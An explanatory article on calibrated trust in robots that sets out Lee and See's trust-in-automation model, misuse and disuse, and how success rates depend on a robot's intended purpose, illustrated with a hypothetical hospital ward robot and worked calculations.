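# Calibrated trust in robots: judging trust by how well the robot does its intended job

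## What is calibrated trust in a robot?

A person's trust in a robot is calibrated when it matches how well the robot can do the job it was built for. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field wanted to know why some operators relied too much on an automatic controller while others refused to use a good one. They concluded that this was partly because both groups had misjudged the machine. Robotics researchers have since adopted this standard.

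*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) applies its ideas about robot design to a humanoid with soft arms that hands a cup of water to an elderly patient. Suppose a robot like this works on a hospital ward, where it succeeds nearly every time when the patient is sitting up but fails about one time in four when the patient is lying down. Two nurses, Ruth and Carl, work with it. Ruth trusts it with every patient and does other things while it makes its round. Carl doesn't trust it with any patient, so he stands beside it during each handover or fetches the water himself.

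Ruth's mistake mainly harms her patients. Some of them end up with a wet bed, and the robot's arm may press on one who cannot pull away. Carl's mistake wastes his time, since a robot that he has to watch saves him no work. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* describes both mistakes as failures of attention: people who trust a machine too much leave it to run alone for too long, and people who trust it too little neglect their other tasks to supervise it. Ruth's mistake is more serious because, as Pagliarani and colleagues point out, overestimating a robot can lead to unexpected physical contact, while underestimating it leaves a useful ability unused. But Carl's mistake tends to persist, because a nurse who keeps the robot idle never finds out what it can do.

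### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a human or a machine, provided it acts on the world on the person's behalf. Under this definition, trust concerns particular goals. Ruth, for example, trusts the robot to get water to her patients, but she may have no view on whether it could lift one of them. The question of trust would hardly arise if the handover were certain to succeed or a spill did no harm.

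A nurse's trust in a robot ought to match the robot's trustworthiness. In Lee and See's diagram of how the two relate, trustworthiness is simply the machine's capability. Pagliarani and colleagues define it more broadly, so that it also depends on whether people can anticipate the robot's movements and form a correct picture of its limits. By their definition, a robot that does its task safely but needs constant watching is not trustworthy. Calibration usually compares trust with capability, the narrower meaning. In either sense, trustworthiness varies with the circumstances. For example, the ward robot is more trustworthy beside a patient who is sitting up. Trustworthiness can also change without any change in trust. If a software update fixed the failures with patients lying down, the robot would become more trustworthy, but the update itself would not change either nurse's opinion.

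Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the robot carry out the handover or acting on what it reports. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Ruth believes the robot can deliver cups without spilling them because she has seen it deliver thirty that way. She comes to feel that she can leave the job to it, plans to send it to the next bay, and sends it. But reliance also depends on other things. Ruth may trust the robot and still pass the cup herself because she is standing by the bed and setting up the robot would take longer. Carl may send it round despite distrusting it on a night when the ward is short of staff.

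People may also have to use a machine they do not trust because an employer or a regulator insists on it. According to Lewis, Sycara and Walker's survey, *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, operators may then "creatively disable" the device. An early experiment also found a gap between trust and behaviour. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the information helped people calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A researcher who measured only confidence would therefore have overestimated the change in behaviour.

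Overtrust is trust that exceeds the robot's capability, and undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") is trust that falls short of it. Both depend on the task. Ruth overtrusts the robot with patients who are lying down, but her trust is about right with other patients. Carl's undertrust is clearest with patients who are sitting up.

Misuse and disuse are errors of reliance, terms taken from a 1997 article on automation by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley of the Honeywell Technology Center. They define misuse as overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a machine or to make biased decisions. Ruth misuses the robot when she leaves it alone with a patient lying flat. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, as when Carl parks the robot in the corridor. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without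 due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it. A hospital that halved the night shift because it had bought the robot would be committing abuse in this sense, and would push Ruth and Carl towards misuse whatever they thought of the machine.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose the ward robot sounds an alarm when a patient seems to be choking. Real choking occurs in one handover in a thousand, and the alarm catches 99 per cent of real cases but also goes off wrongly in 2 per cent of ordinary handovers. In a thousand handovers, it will sound about 21 times, and about 20 of those alarms will be false. Carl soon stops coming when he hears it. His low opinion of the alarm is fairly accurate, but he may still miss the one patient who needed him. Disuse therefore does not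 by itself prove undertrust. Lee and See hold that misuse and disuse depend only partly on how well trust matches capability.

### What changes when the machine is a robot

Most of the research behind this vocabulary dealt with autopilots, alarms and the controllers of industrial plants. Lee and See define automation broadly, as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Robots fit this definition, and the same terms apply to them. But the capability that trust should match is harder to know for a robot.

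One reason is that a robot moves among people. The operator of a paper mill had a job and some training, whereas the ward robot passes patients, visitors and porters. A visitor who steps across the path of its arm relies on it to stop, very likely without thinking about it. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore include bystanders as well as users among the people whose reliance a robot should support. They consider the problem commercially urgent because more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have already worked in private homes, and companies such as Tesla, Figure and 1X are developing far more capable machines for homes and workplaces. Capability also includes more than success at the task, since a robot might deliver every cup and still hit the patient's hand too hard.

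A robot's appearance also affects trust. People judge a robot by its looks quickly and largely automatically, before it has done anything, and they infer abilities it may not have. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a robot that lacks those abilities as breaking an appearance promise. Soft robots are an awkward case for Pagliarani and colleagues, several of whom work on them. Patients tend to see a soft arm as gentle, but softness alone does not limit the force of contact, and a soft arm can do harm if it moves fast or releases stored elastic energy. In one caregiving study, a single brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly raised people's trust in robots. This does not show that their trust became better calibrated, and a few minutes with a gripper give a person little evidence for judging that. Appearance can also lead to undertrust, as when a stiff metal arm regulates its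 force very carefully but gives no sign of doing so.

Lewis and colleagues distinguish conventional automation, which performs the specific actions its designers programmed, from autonomous robots, which have some capacity to respond to circumstances the designers did not anticipate. Ruth's thirty successful cups are good evidence about the thirty-first if the next patient resembles the others, but much weaker evidence if that patient reaches for the cup with a bandaged hand or falls asleep halfway through. The robot may also change while the nurse's impression of it stays the same. Pagliarani and colleagues describe how learned behaviour can improve after users have stopped updating their first impression, and how hardware can wear out while months of uneventful use make them more confident.

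### From human trust to machines, and from machines to robots

The study of trust in machines started from the study of trust between people. In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber analysed trust as the expectations that the natural and social order will persist, that people will perform their roles with technical competence, and that those with a duty of care will put others' interests before their own. Two years later the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described how trust develops in close relationships. As Lee and See summarise it, trust is based at first on predictability, or how well partners can anticipate each other's behaviour. Later it is based on dependability, and in a mature relationship on faith, a general judgement that goes beyond the partner's past behaviour.

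Bonnie Muir extended these ideas to machines in a 1987 paper on decision aids, programs that advise a human operator. Of Barber's expectations, technical competence carries over most easily. A robot can be good or bad at handing over cups, but it is less clear what it would mean for the robot to owe the patient anything. The order in which trust develops is also uncertain. Lewis and colleagues note that later work on automatic controllers found that faith predicted trust better early in the relationship than late, which suggests that people start with some faith in a machine but expect another person to earn it.

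The lasting part of Muir's paper was its aim of calibrating a user's trust in a decision aid. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises Muir's recommendations. Designers should help users see how trustworthy the system is, let them adjust the criteria by which they judge it, and help them decide which functions to hand over. If one dimension of trust is badly calibrated, designers should find it and recalibrate it. On the ward, this might be done without changing the robot, by showing Carl its record with patients who are sitting up and agreeing with Ruth that she will take the other patients herself.

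It is slightly unclear who coined the term. Mehrotra and colleagues credit the experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, who defined calibration as the relation between the user's *reliance* and the system's reliability. Lee and See cite Muir and define it as the relation between trust and capability. The difference matters because a nurse who distrusts the robot but uses it sensibly on the ward manager's orders would count as well calibrated under Bauhs and Cooke's definition. Lee and See's definition became standard.

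Robotics researchers took up the idea soon afterwards. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a 2007 paper by Freedy and colleagues that proposed measures for detecting overtrust and undertrust in people working with robots. They also mention a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of the factors that affect trust in robots. By the time of the survey by Lewis and colleagues, trust in robots had become its own subject, but it still borrowed most of its concepts from research on automation.

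### From raising trust to matching it

Much of the research on trust in technology aimed simply to increase that trust. Beltrão and colleagues explain that higher trust once seemed crucial for getting people to adopt new systems. Work on calibration grew slowly by comparison, and Mehrotra and colleagues date its rapid growth to between 2012 and 2022.

The argument for calibrating trust rather than simply raising it starts from the fact that both too much trust and too little do damage. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. A campaign to raise trust would have helped somewhat in the mills but made matters worse on the ship.

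The same holds within a single ward. Suppose a friendlier face makes both nurses trust the robot more. Carl's trust moves closer to what the robot can do, but Ruth's was already too high for patients who are lying down, and it moves further away. Average trust has risen, yet some patients are at greater risk than before. The average can mislead even when nobody's trust changes. If Ruth's and Carl's errors are equal and opposite, their average trust is exactly right although both nurses are wrong. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) accordingly treats calibration as separate from the amount of trust.

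A fixed range of trust scores cannot establish whether trust is calibrated, because it doesn't account for how well the system works. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 938 people about police facial recognition or biometric payment, after a short video on the technology, and used the answers to help researchers interpret scores on a trust questionnaire. They suggest that trust should generally be moderate to high, and that the answer "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust. This is a sensible warning about systems whose performance the respondents have never seen. But complete trust may be close to correct for a robot that almost never fails, and even moderate trust is too much for one that drops every other cup.

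Calibrating trust is also a means to appropriate reliance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, names appropriate reliance, not trust, as the key objective of human-factors research. Pagliarani and colleagues want designers to maximise the robot's trustworthiness and, as a separate job, to match people's expectations to whatever level it has reached. Matching expectations alone would not be worth much. If the robot drops every other cup and both nurses know it, their trust is perfectly calibrated, but the patients still don't get all their drinks.

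## What did Lee and See claim?

The standard account of trust in machines comes from a review that John Lee and Katrina See of the University of Iowa published in the journal *Human Factors* in 2004. Studies of trust in automation had multiplied by then and often seemed to contradict each other. Lee and See tried to combine them in a single model, together with research on trust between romantic partners, colleagues and firms. Their main claim is that trust guides, but does not completely determine, people's reliance on a machine when the machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers every situation.

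Earlier researchers had disagreed about what trust is. Some defined it as an expectation, for example that another person will keep a promise. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in the most widely used definition, published in 1995, described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Others defined it as the resulting behaviour, or as the state of being at risk. When Ruth sends the ward robot to a patient, she expects it to deliver the cup, is willing to leave it alone with him, and then walks away. Each group used "trust" for a different part of this sequence.

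Lee and See used Ajzen and Fishbein's chain of belief, attitude, intention and behaviour to order the steps that lead a person to rely on a machine, and to ask what else affects each step. A person's beliefs depend on experience and available information. An attitude is an emotional evaluation of those beliefs. Trust is one such attitude, and it combines with others, such as self-confidence and feeling overworked, to form an intention to rely on the machine.

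Lee and See define trust as an attitude because defining it as an intention or a behaviour would confuse it with other influences, such as workload and self-confidence. Suppose Carl gets three new patients in an hour and lets the robot take the water round. A researcher who defined trust as willingness to rely would record a rise in his trust, when only his workload had risen. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In a 1994 study by Lee and Neville Moray, operators tended to use manual control when they had little trust in the automatic controller and a lot of confidence in themselves. A nurse with very steady hands may likewise pass every cup herself and still trust the robot.

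### An attitude that rests on beliefs

Lee and See define trust as an "attitude that an agent will help" a person. Later writers often call trust a belief instead. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, attribute to Lee and See a quoted definition that begins "the belief that a technology will help", but that wording does not appear in the 2004 paper. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, also cite the paper for a definition of trust as a belief. Beltrão and colleagues call trust a belief in one sentence and an attitude in the next.

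Lee and See state explicitly that trust affects reliance "as an attitude rather than as a belief, intention, or behavior". Their definition is still easy to misread as describing a belief, because its wording is unusual. People normally speak of an attitude *towards* a robot and a belief *that* it will help them, but Lee and See define trust as an attitude *that* it will help.

The difference between trust and belief matters when somebody tries to correct a nurse's trust. Suppose the ward manager shows Carl the robot's record, and he now believes that it succeeds with 98 of every 100 patients who are sitting up. On Lee and See's account, he may accept the figure and still feel uneasy about leaving the robot alone. That unease is part of his trust, so his trust may still not be calibrated. A researcher who asked him only for the success rate would miss the unease.

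Treating trust as an attitude also makes it harder to check whether the trust is appropriate. Anyone with the robot's record can check a belief about its success rate, but Lee and See do not say how comfortable a person ought to feel about a robot that succeeds 98 per cent of the time. In *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues wanted to formally define appropriate trust in teams of people and artificial agents, and they explicitly represent trust as a belief about trustworthiness. This makes it easier to state what it means for trust to match trustworthiness, but it leaves out Carl's unease unless he holds some further belief that explains it.

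An experiment by Xie and colleagues bears on this question, although they did not design it to. They recruited 400 people online to work with a simulated drone that searched for targets, made maps and fought fires. In each scenario, participants could let the drone choose where to go or give up points to take control. Some drones were more capable than others, and some took more risks. The main analysis covers the 200 participants who were told their partner was a robot. Their ratings of the drone's capability and of its intention (mainly whether it chose the riskier option) both predicted their overall trust, and capability was the stronger predictor. But the part of their trust that these two ratings did not explain also predicted whether they let the drone decide.

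That is what one would expect if trust contains more than beliefs about capability and intention. It doesn't prove that the rest is a feeling, since it could be other beliefs about the drone. Another result doesn't fit the chain well. If beliefs affected behaviour only through trust, adding the two belief ratings to the trust rating should not have helped explain the decisions. But a statistical model that used overall trust alone fitted the decisions clearly worse than one that also included the beliefs. For instance, participants who liked risk were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought was risk-seeking, and cautious participants were less willing. This may be because the trust rating in each scenario came from a single statement, which could have been too crude to capture the whole attitude.

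### Performance, process and purpose

The beliefs behind trust can be about what a machine does, how it works, or why somebody built it. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose, following a 1992 paper by Lee and Moray. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, illustrate them with a manufacturing robot. Performance information describes the robot's past and present operation, such as the fact that it places 90 per cent of items correctly. Process information describes its algorithms and whether they suit the situation. This robot follows a pre-programmed schedule, so it cannot move an object that the schedule leaves out. Purpose information covers what the designers meant the robot to do. They built this one to lift parts of up to 10 kilograms and gave it no means of sensing a person in its workspace.

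The success rate alone would be a poor guide for this worker. Even if the robot had placed nine items in ten correctly for years in an empty workspace, its record would not show what would happen to someone who stepped inside.

The three headings come from research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had concluded that trust in a person rests on that person's ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See match these to performance, process and purpose, and sort the findings of 13 other studies in the same way. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) presents their model as an expansion of the one by Mayer and colleagues. That is fair for the headings, but Lee and See did not adopt Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as willingness.

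Benevolence was the hardest of the three to carry over, because a robot has no goodwill towards a patient. According to *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), Lee and See replaced it with the designer's intention. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* instead maps benevolence to a robot's warmth and communication style. These substitutes are very different, since a company could give a warm voice to a robot it had built with little thought for the patient. The designer's intention may also explain less as machines make more of their own decisions. Lee and See wrote in 2004 that automation did not show truly autonomous behaviour, but by 2021 Chiou and Lee's *Trusting Automation* gave increasingly capable automation as one reason to reframe the whole subject.

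The three headings overlap a little. Predictability comes under performance in Lee and See's text but under process in their table. Purpose covers both why a machine was built and whether people are using it as its designers intended. Even if the ward robot's designers wanted only to help frail patients, a nurse would still be wrong to trust it to lift one out of bed. Some evidence suggests that people do judge the three separately. When Lee and Moray asked participants to rate their trust in a pasteurisation system on three scales, changes in how well the system worked affected the performance ratings most, while the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most.

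People seldom have direct information of all three kinds, so they infer one from another. Ruth sees the robot's arm slow down whenever a patient moves. She concludes that it tracks the patient's hands, and therefore that its designers took care to avoid hitting people. People also infer in the opposite direction. A visitor who reads that the robot is meant for frail patients may assume that it limits its force, and so expect a gentle handover. Lee and See warn that trust will suffer if an inference conflicts with what people observe, or if two kinds of information conflict. A false inference can also leave trust too high for a long time. If the arm really slows because of a worn motor, Ruth will keep expecting it to avoid patients until it hits one.

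This helps explain why people may start with faith in a machine instead of developing it last. Lee and See point out that the operators in one such experiment, by Muir and Moray, had read a description of the machine's purpose before they had much experience with it. People base their trust on whatever information they have at the time. Lee and See also suggest that trust with several bases is more stable than trust with only one, though the studies they cite for this are about relationships between people.

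### Trust plotted against capability

Lee and See's best-known diagram is a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. Trust is calibrated on the line, too high above it and too low below it. In the graph's labels, Lee and See write that overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse. In the caption they write only "may lead", which fits better with their view that reliance has causes other than trust.

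Suppose the hospital scores trust and capability from 0 to 100. The robot's capability is 98 with patients who are sitting up and 75 with patients who are lying down. Ruth's trust is 97 in both cases, so she is 1 point below the line for patients sitting up and 22 points above it for those lying down. Carl's trust is 20 in both cases, so he is 78 points below the line for patients sitting up and 55 below it for those lying down. Later researchers turned distances like these into formulas, but Lee and See give neither a formula nor a common scale for the two axes.

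Resolution is the extent to which a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. Ruth and Carl have no resolution here, because a 23-point difference in capability makes no difference to their trust. A third nurse, Amina, might have a trust of 68 for sitting patients and 45 for those lying down. She would underrate the robot by 30 points in both cases, so her calibration would be worse than Ruth's. But her resolution would be perfect, and she would know which patients to watch if she could watch only some of them. An average calibration score would not reflect this advantage.

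Specificity describes what a person's trust applies to. With high functional specificity, a nurse trusts each of the robot's functions according to how well it works. If the choking alarm keeps going off for no reason, she stops trusting the alarm but still trusts the arm. With low functional specificity, she has the same level of trust in the whole robot. People seem able to make such distinctions. Lee and See cite two experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

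Temporal specificity is the extent to which trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. Amina shows it when her trust drops as a patient lies back on the pillow. A nurse without it bases trust on the robot's long-run average performance, and so trusts the robot too little with sitting patients and too much with the others. Lee and See add that low temporal specificity acts like a delay in adjusting trust. A nurse may still avoid the robot because of a fault that engineers repaired last week, then return to it just as a new fault appears.

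Sanneman and Shah's example of functional specificity looks more like temporal specificity under Lee and See's definitions. Sanneman and Shah describe a partly self-driving vehicle that drives worse on city streets than on highways because it has much less training data from cities. The vehicle's function is the same in both places, but the situation differs. They also point out that no driver can learn how the vehicle performs in every situation, so an overall figure, such as the number of miles between failures, gives the driver a starting point for trust in a new one.

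### How people arrive at trust

People can have good information about a machine and still trust it too much or too little, because they process information in different ways. When they process it analytically, they reason from evidence about what the machine will probably do and how bad a failure would be. Carl would be doing this if he read the robot's log and worked out how many cups it spills in a week. Lee and See think that describing trust this way helps show how much trust people *should* have, but that it probably overstates how much they actually calculate, since even experts seldom compare all their options consciously.

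The analogical route takes less effort. People put the machine in a category and trust it as they would others of its kind, or they go by rules, reputation and gossip. Carl may distrust the cup robot because it resembles a laundry robot that once knocked over a drip stand. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that gossip could affect how people respond to alarms. People normally respond more slowly to an alarm that often goes off falsely, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the delay.

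The affective route, which works through emotion, has the most influence on behaviour in Lee and See's model. Analysis and analogy both shape a person's feelings about a machine, and those feelings affect which information the person notices and how they interpret it. Ruth, who feels at ease with the robot, may blame a spill on the patient's shaky hand, while Carl may see the same spill as typical of the robot.

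Much of Lee and See's evidence for the power of emotion comes from research that did not involve machines. In one set of experiments, people chose between risky and safer gambles. Before healthy participants could say which choices were risky, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to make one. Patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion did much worse, although their reasoning was intact. This is good evidence that emotion contributes to decisions under uncertainty, but it is only indirect evidence about trust in a robot. Lee and See claim only that emotional reactions "may be a critical element of trust". They also quote a boiler operator who judged the furnace by its sounds, colours and smells until the plant moved him to a computerised control room. "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells," he said. His discomfort might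 have been a fair response to having less information.

### Why distrust can last

Lee and See draw their full model as a loop because trust affects whether people use a machine, and using it affects their trust. A person who distrusts a machine is unlikely to use it, learns little about what it can do, and so has no reason to trust it more. Carl is in this position when he leaves the robot in the corridor. A similar loop can sustain overtrust. People check a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust may keep growing even if the machine occasionally fails. Ruth, for example, doesn't see the spills that happen after she has left the bay.

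The loop can turn a small initial difference into a large one. Suppose two new nurses have nearly the same opinion of the robot, but one is barely willing to try it and the other is not. The first sees it succeed with most patients and comes to trust it, while the second keeps carrying cups and may trust it even less over time. Lee and See think this may explain why people in the same experiment often ended up with very different levels of trust, and why some chose fully automatic control and others fully manual control.

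The strength of the loop depends on what the machine does. Operators can check a device that points out possible targets against what they see for themselves, even if they never rely on it. But they can see how well an automatic pump controller works only when they let it run the pump. The ward robot has functions of both types. Carl can compare its choking alarm with the patient in front of him, but he can judge its handovers only if he lets it carry them out.

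Carl could still get out of the loop by watching the robot work for Ruth, or by listening to her opinion of it. Trust spreads this way in organisations. But Ruth overtrusts the robot with patients who are lying down, so Carl would have to decide how much to trust her judgement. Lee and See call this "meta trust", and note that researchers had not yet studied how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for a machine. Lee and Moray had, however, written an equation for how one person's trust changes over time.

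### Appropriate trust and "trustable" machines

Lee and See first advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust". Most of their other advice follows from their model. They say designers should show users how the machine has performed in the past and how this depended on the situation. This would help a nurse distinguish how well it works with patients who are sitting up from how well it works with those lying down. Designers should also explain what the machine is for and show how it reaches its results, in terms users can follow. Training should cover the same matters. Lee and See also advise caution about human-like features such as a conversational voice, because these can lead people to expect abilities that the machine lacks. They called all of this advice tentative, and much of the testing came later.

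Following this advice would make a machine "trustable", meaning that its capability is clear enough for people to adjust their reliance to it. Trustworthy automation, by contrast, performs efficiently and reliably. A robot that succeeded 97 per cent of the time but gave nurses no clue about when it would fail would be fairly trustworthy but not very trustable. Because no designer can rule out every error, worn part or unexpected event, Lee and See think it important that machines be trustable as well.

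The two aims can conflict, since the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may then sometimes be the better choice. They give no example, but here is one from the ward. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 handovers involve patients who are sitting up. A complex robot attempts all 1,000 and fails in 30, with no pattern that the nurses can see. A simple robot works only with patients who are sitting up, and fails with 8 of the 800. Used alone, the simple robot serves 792 patients and the complex one serves 970. But every nurse knows which patients the simple robot can't serve. If the nurses serve those 200 themselves without a spill, the ward will have only 8 failures instead of 30.

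The nurses would carry 200 cups to prevent 22 failures, or about nine cups for each. That is worth their time if a failure means an arm pressing on a patient who cannot move, but doubtful if it means a damp sheet on a night when the ward is short of staff. The argument also depends on somebody being there to adjust how much they rely on the robot. It is weak when the robot must stop its arm in a fraction of a second, and Lee and See would leave some time-critical decisions to the machine. They also wanted researchers to study how much better displays and training could reduce the conflict. If the complex robot could warn the nurses before its riskiest handovers, they might prevent most of the 30 failures by taking over a few dozen cups, and the hospital would have little reason to buy the simpler robot.

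## When does a robot's performance justify trust?

To trust a robot the right amount, a person has to know what it can do. Lee and See put capability on one axis of their diagram, but the diagram does not show how to measure it for a particular robot. The usual approach is to measure how well the robot does its intended job, for the users and in the conditions its maker had in mind. On this view, a person's trust is justified to the extent that it matches the measured performance.

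Asking whether to trust a robot for a particular purpose keeps the question narrow enough to answer. Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, argue that researchers should ask how far, and for which purpose, it is suitable to trust robots, not only how to make people trust them more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* likewise describes trust between people as usually trust to do a particular thing. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, give the example of a medical program that people may trust for medical advice but not for legal advice.

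### What a success rate leaves out

The ward robot succeeds in 98 per cent of handovers with patients who are sitting up and 75 per cent with those lying down. On a ward where 800 of every 1,000 handovers are with sitting patients, it will succeed 934 times. On a ward for people recovering from hip surgery, where only 300 are, the same robot will succeed 819 times. A salesman's figure of "93 per cent" therefore reflects the patients on the first ward as much as the robot, and a nurse on the hip ward who believes it will overtrust the robot.

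The figure also depends on what counts as success. A handover might be counted as successful if the cup reaches the patient's hand, or only if no water spills on the way.

Safety depends on the user too. Pagliarani and colleagues define a safety margin of 1 − F/F<sub>max</sub>, where F is the force of contact between the robot and a person, and F<sub>max</sub> is the largest force allowable for that person in that situation. A negative margin means that the robot has exceeded the limit. Suppose the arm presses with a force of 40 newtons. If the limit is 80 newtons for a healthy visitor and 30 for a frail patient, the margin is 0.5 for the visitor and about −0.33 for the patient, so the push is acceptable only for the visitor. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want any safety claim to name the intended users, the task, the environment, the kinds of contact allowed, and any training or protective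 equipment that it assumes. If the robot cannot tell how vulnerable somebody is, it should apply the cautious limit.

A test is useful only if its conditions resemble those of the real job. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) compares trust in an AI system's record with trust in a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. The paper describes this as, in essence, trust in the evaluation. It assumes that the test cases represent the cases the system will meet, that those cases will not change much afterwards, and that a good score means the system can do what people trust it to do. A company that tested the ward robot on its own engineers would break the first assumption, since engineers sit up, hold out a steady hand and know what the arm is about to do. Records from the ward would be more realistic, but the hospital cannot choose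 which patients appear in them. If few patients lie flat in the first month, the records will contain little about such patients.

A robot with a poor overall success rate can still be very useful if its users know when it will succeed. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows users which kinds of case the model tends to get right, they can anticipate when it will be correct, even though its accuracy has not changed. Similarly, a robot that succeeded with every sitting patient and failed with every patient lying down would score 50 per cent on a ward with equal numbers of each. A nurse who knew this pattern could avoid the failures by using the robot only with sitting patients.

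### Unintended uses and vague purposes

Suppose a second robot carries cups of tea from the kitchen to patients' bedside tables. Its makers intend it for level hospital corridors, where it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. In summer the nurses also send it along a gravel path in the garden, where it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A nurse who expects it to succeed 95 per cent of the time in both places is right about the corridors but overtrusts it by 35 percentage points in the garden.

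The makers' purpose for the robot mainly determines where their tests apply, not how well it works. The robot's good record indoors is therefore poor evidence that it will work in the garden, and spilling tea in the garden is poor evidence that it will fail indoors. But the robot can still earn trust for a use its makers didn't intend. Jacovi and colleagues call whatever a person trusts a machine to do a "contract", which need not be the task its developers trained it for. In one of their examples, a model is useless for classifying medical samples but reveals correlations that give researchers leads on the causes of a disease. If the nurses tried the tea robot on a paved path a few hundred times and it nearly always succeeded, they would have good reason to trust it there, though the hospital rather than the maker would be responsible for the evidence.

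A vague purpose causes more trouble because nobody can say what the success rate should measure. Suppose the company promises only that its tea robot "supports hydration". The robot delivers 95 out of 100 cups, and patients drink 50. Its success rate is 95 per cent at delivering tea and 50 per cent at getting patients to drink, or far less if most of those patients would have drunk something anyway. A nurse whose trust is 95 and a doctor whose trust is 50 may both be well calibrated, each to a different job. The vague purpose also lets the company quote whichever figure looks better.

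Benk and Sokol (2026) turn this difficulty into a general objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They point out that calibration presupposes a known, fixed standard of correctness and a settled list of goals and options. Decision theorists call problems like this "small worlds". In a "large world", people know only some of the goals and possible outcomes. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI tool which path to take. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. But that path has no trees for shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and injures their head. The tool is right about the distance, but there is no agreed answer to whether it chose the right path, because nobody had settled what the path was supposed to be good for.

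Delivering a cup to a bedside table is close to a small world, so the objection barely applies to it, but keeping a lonely patient company is much further from one. She may want efficient service in her first week and find in the second that she misses talking to the nurse who used to bring the tea. The standard for judging the robot has then changed while she was using it. The hospital could avoid the problem by defining the job as delivery within ten minutes without a spill. Benk and Sokol complain that many experimenters do this and end up studying a different problem from the one they began with. The hospital's narrow definition is harmless as long as the staff remember that it doesn't measure loneliness.

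### When it pays to rely on a robot

Even a nurse who knows exactly how well a robot works still has to decide whether to use it. Let B be what the ward gains when the tea robot succeeds, compared with a nurse carrying the cup, and let C be what it loses when the robot fails. If the robot succeeds with probability p, the expected gain from relying on it is pB − (1 − p)C. That is above zero when

p > C/(B + C).

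In this example, the benefit B is 1, which represents the few minutes a nurse saves. If the robot is carrying cold water, the loss from a failure might be 9, since somebody has to mop the floor and fetch another cup. The robot must then succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to justify trust. If it is carrying scalding tea, the loss might be 99, and the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

| | Failure costs 9 | Failure costs 99 |
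|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed | Over 90% | Over 99% |
| Expected gain per trip in the corridor (95% success) | +0.5 | −4 |
| Expected gain per trip in the garden (60% success) | −3 | −39 |

A nurse who correctly believes that the robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time in the corridor should send it with the water and carry the tea herself. Her belief is equally accurate in both cases, so accurate trust is different from wise reliance. Lee and See note that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. Even the robot's 60 per cent success rate in the garden would be good enough for collecting empty plastic cups, provided that the harm from dropping one was less than one and a half times the benefit of a successful trip.

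The formula leaves out the nurse's own mistakes. If she spills three cups in every hundred, and her spills do the same damage as the robot's, the thresholds fall to 87 and 96 per cent. The formula also covers only two options, and she may have others. Benk and Sokol use Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit's list of strategies for coping with uncertainty, which includes delegating a decision and proceeding by small steps. The nurse could let the robot bring the hot tea to the foot of the bed and carry it the last metre herself. If that halved the time she saved but cut the harm from a failure from 99 to 1, the expected gain would rise from −4 to +0.4.

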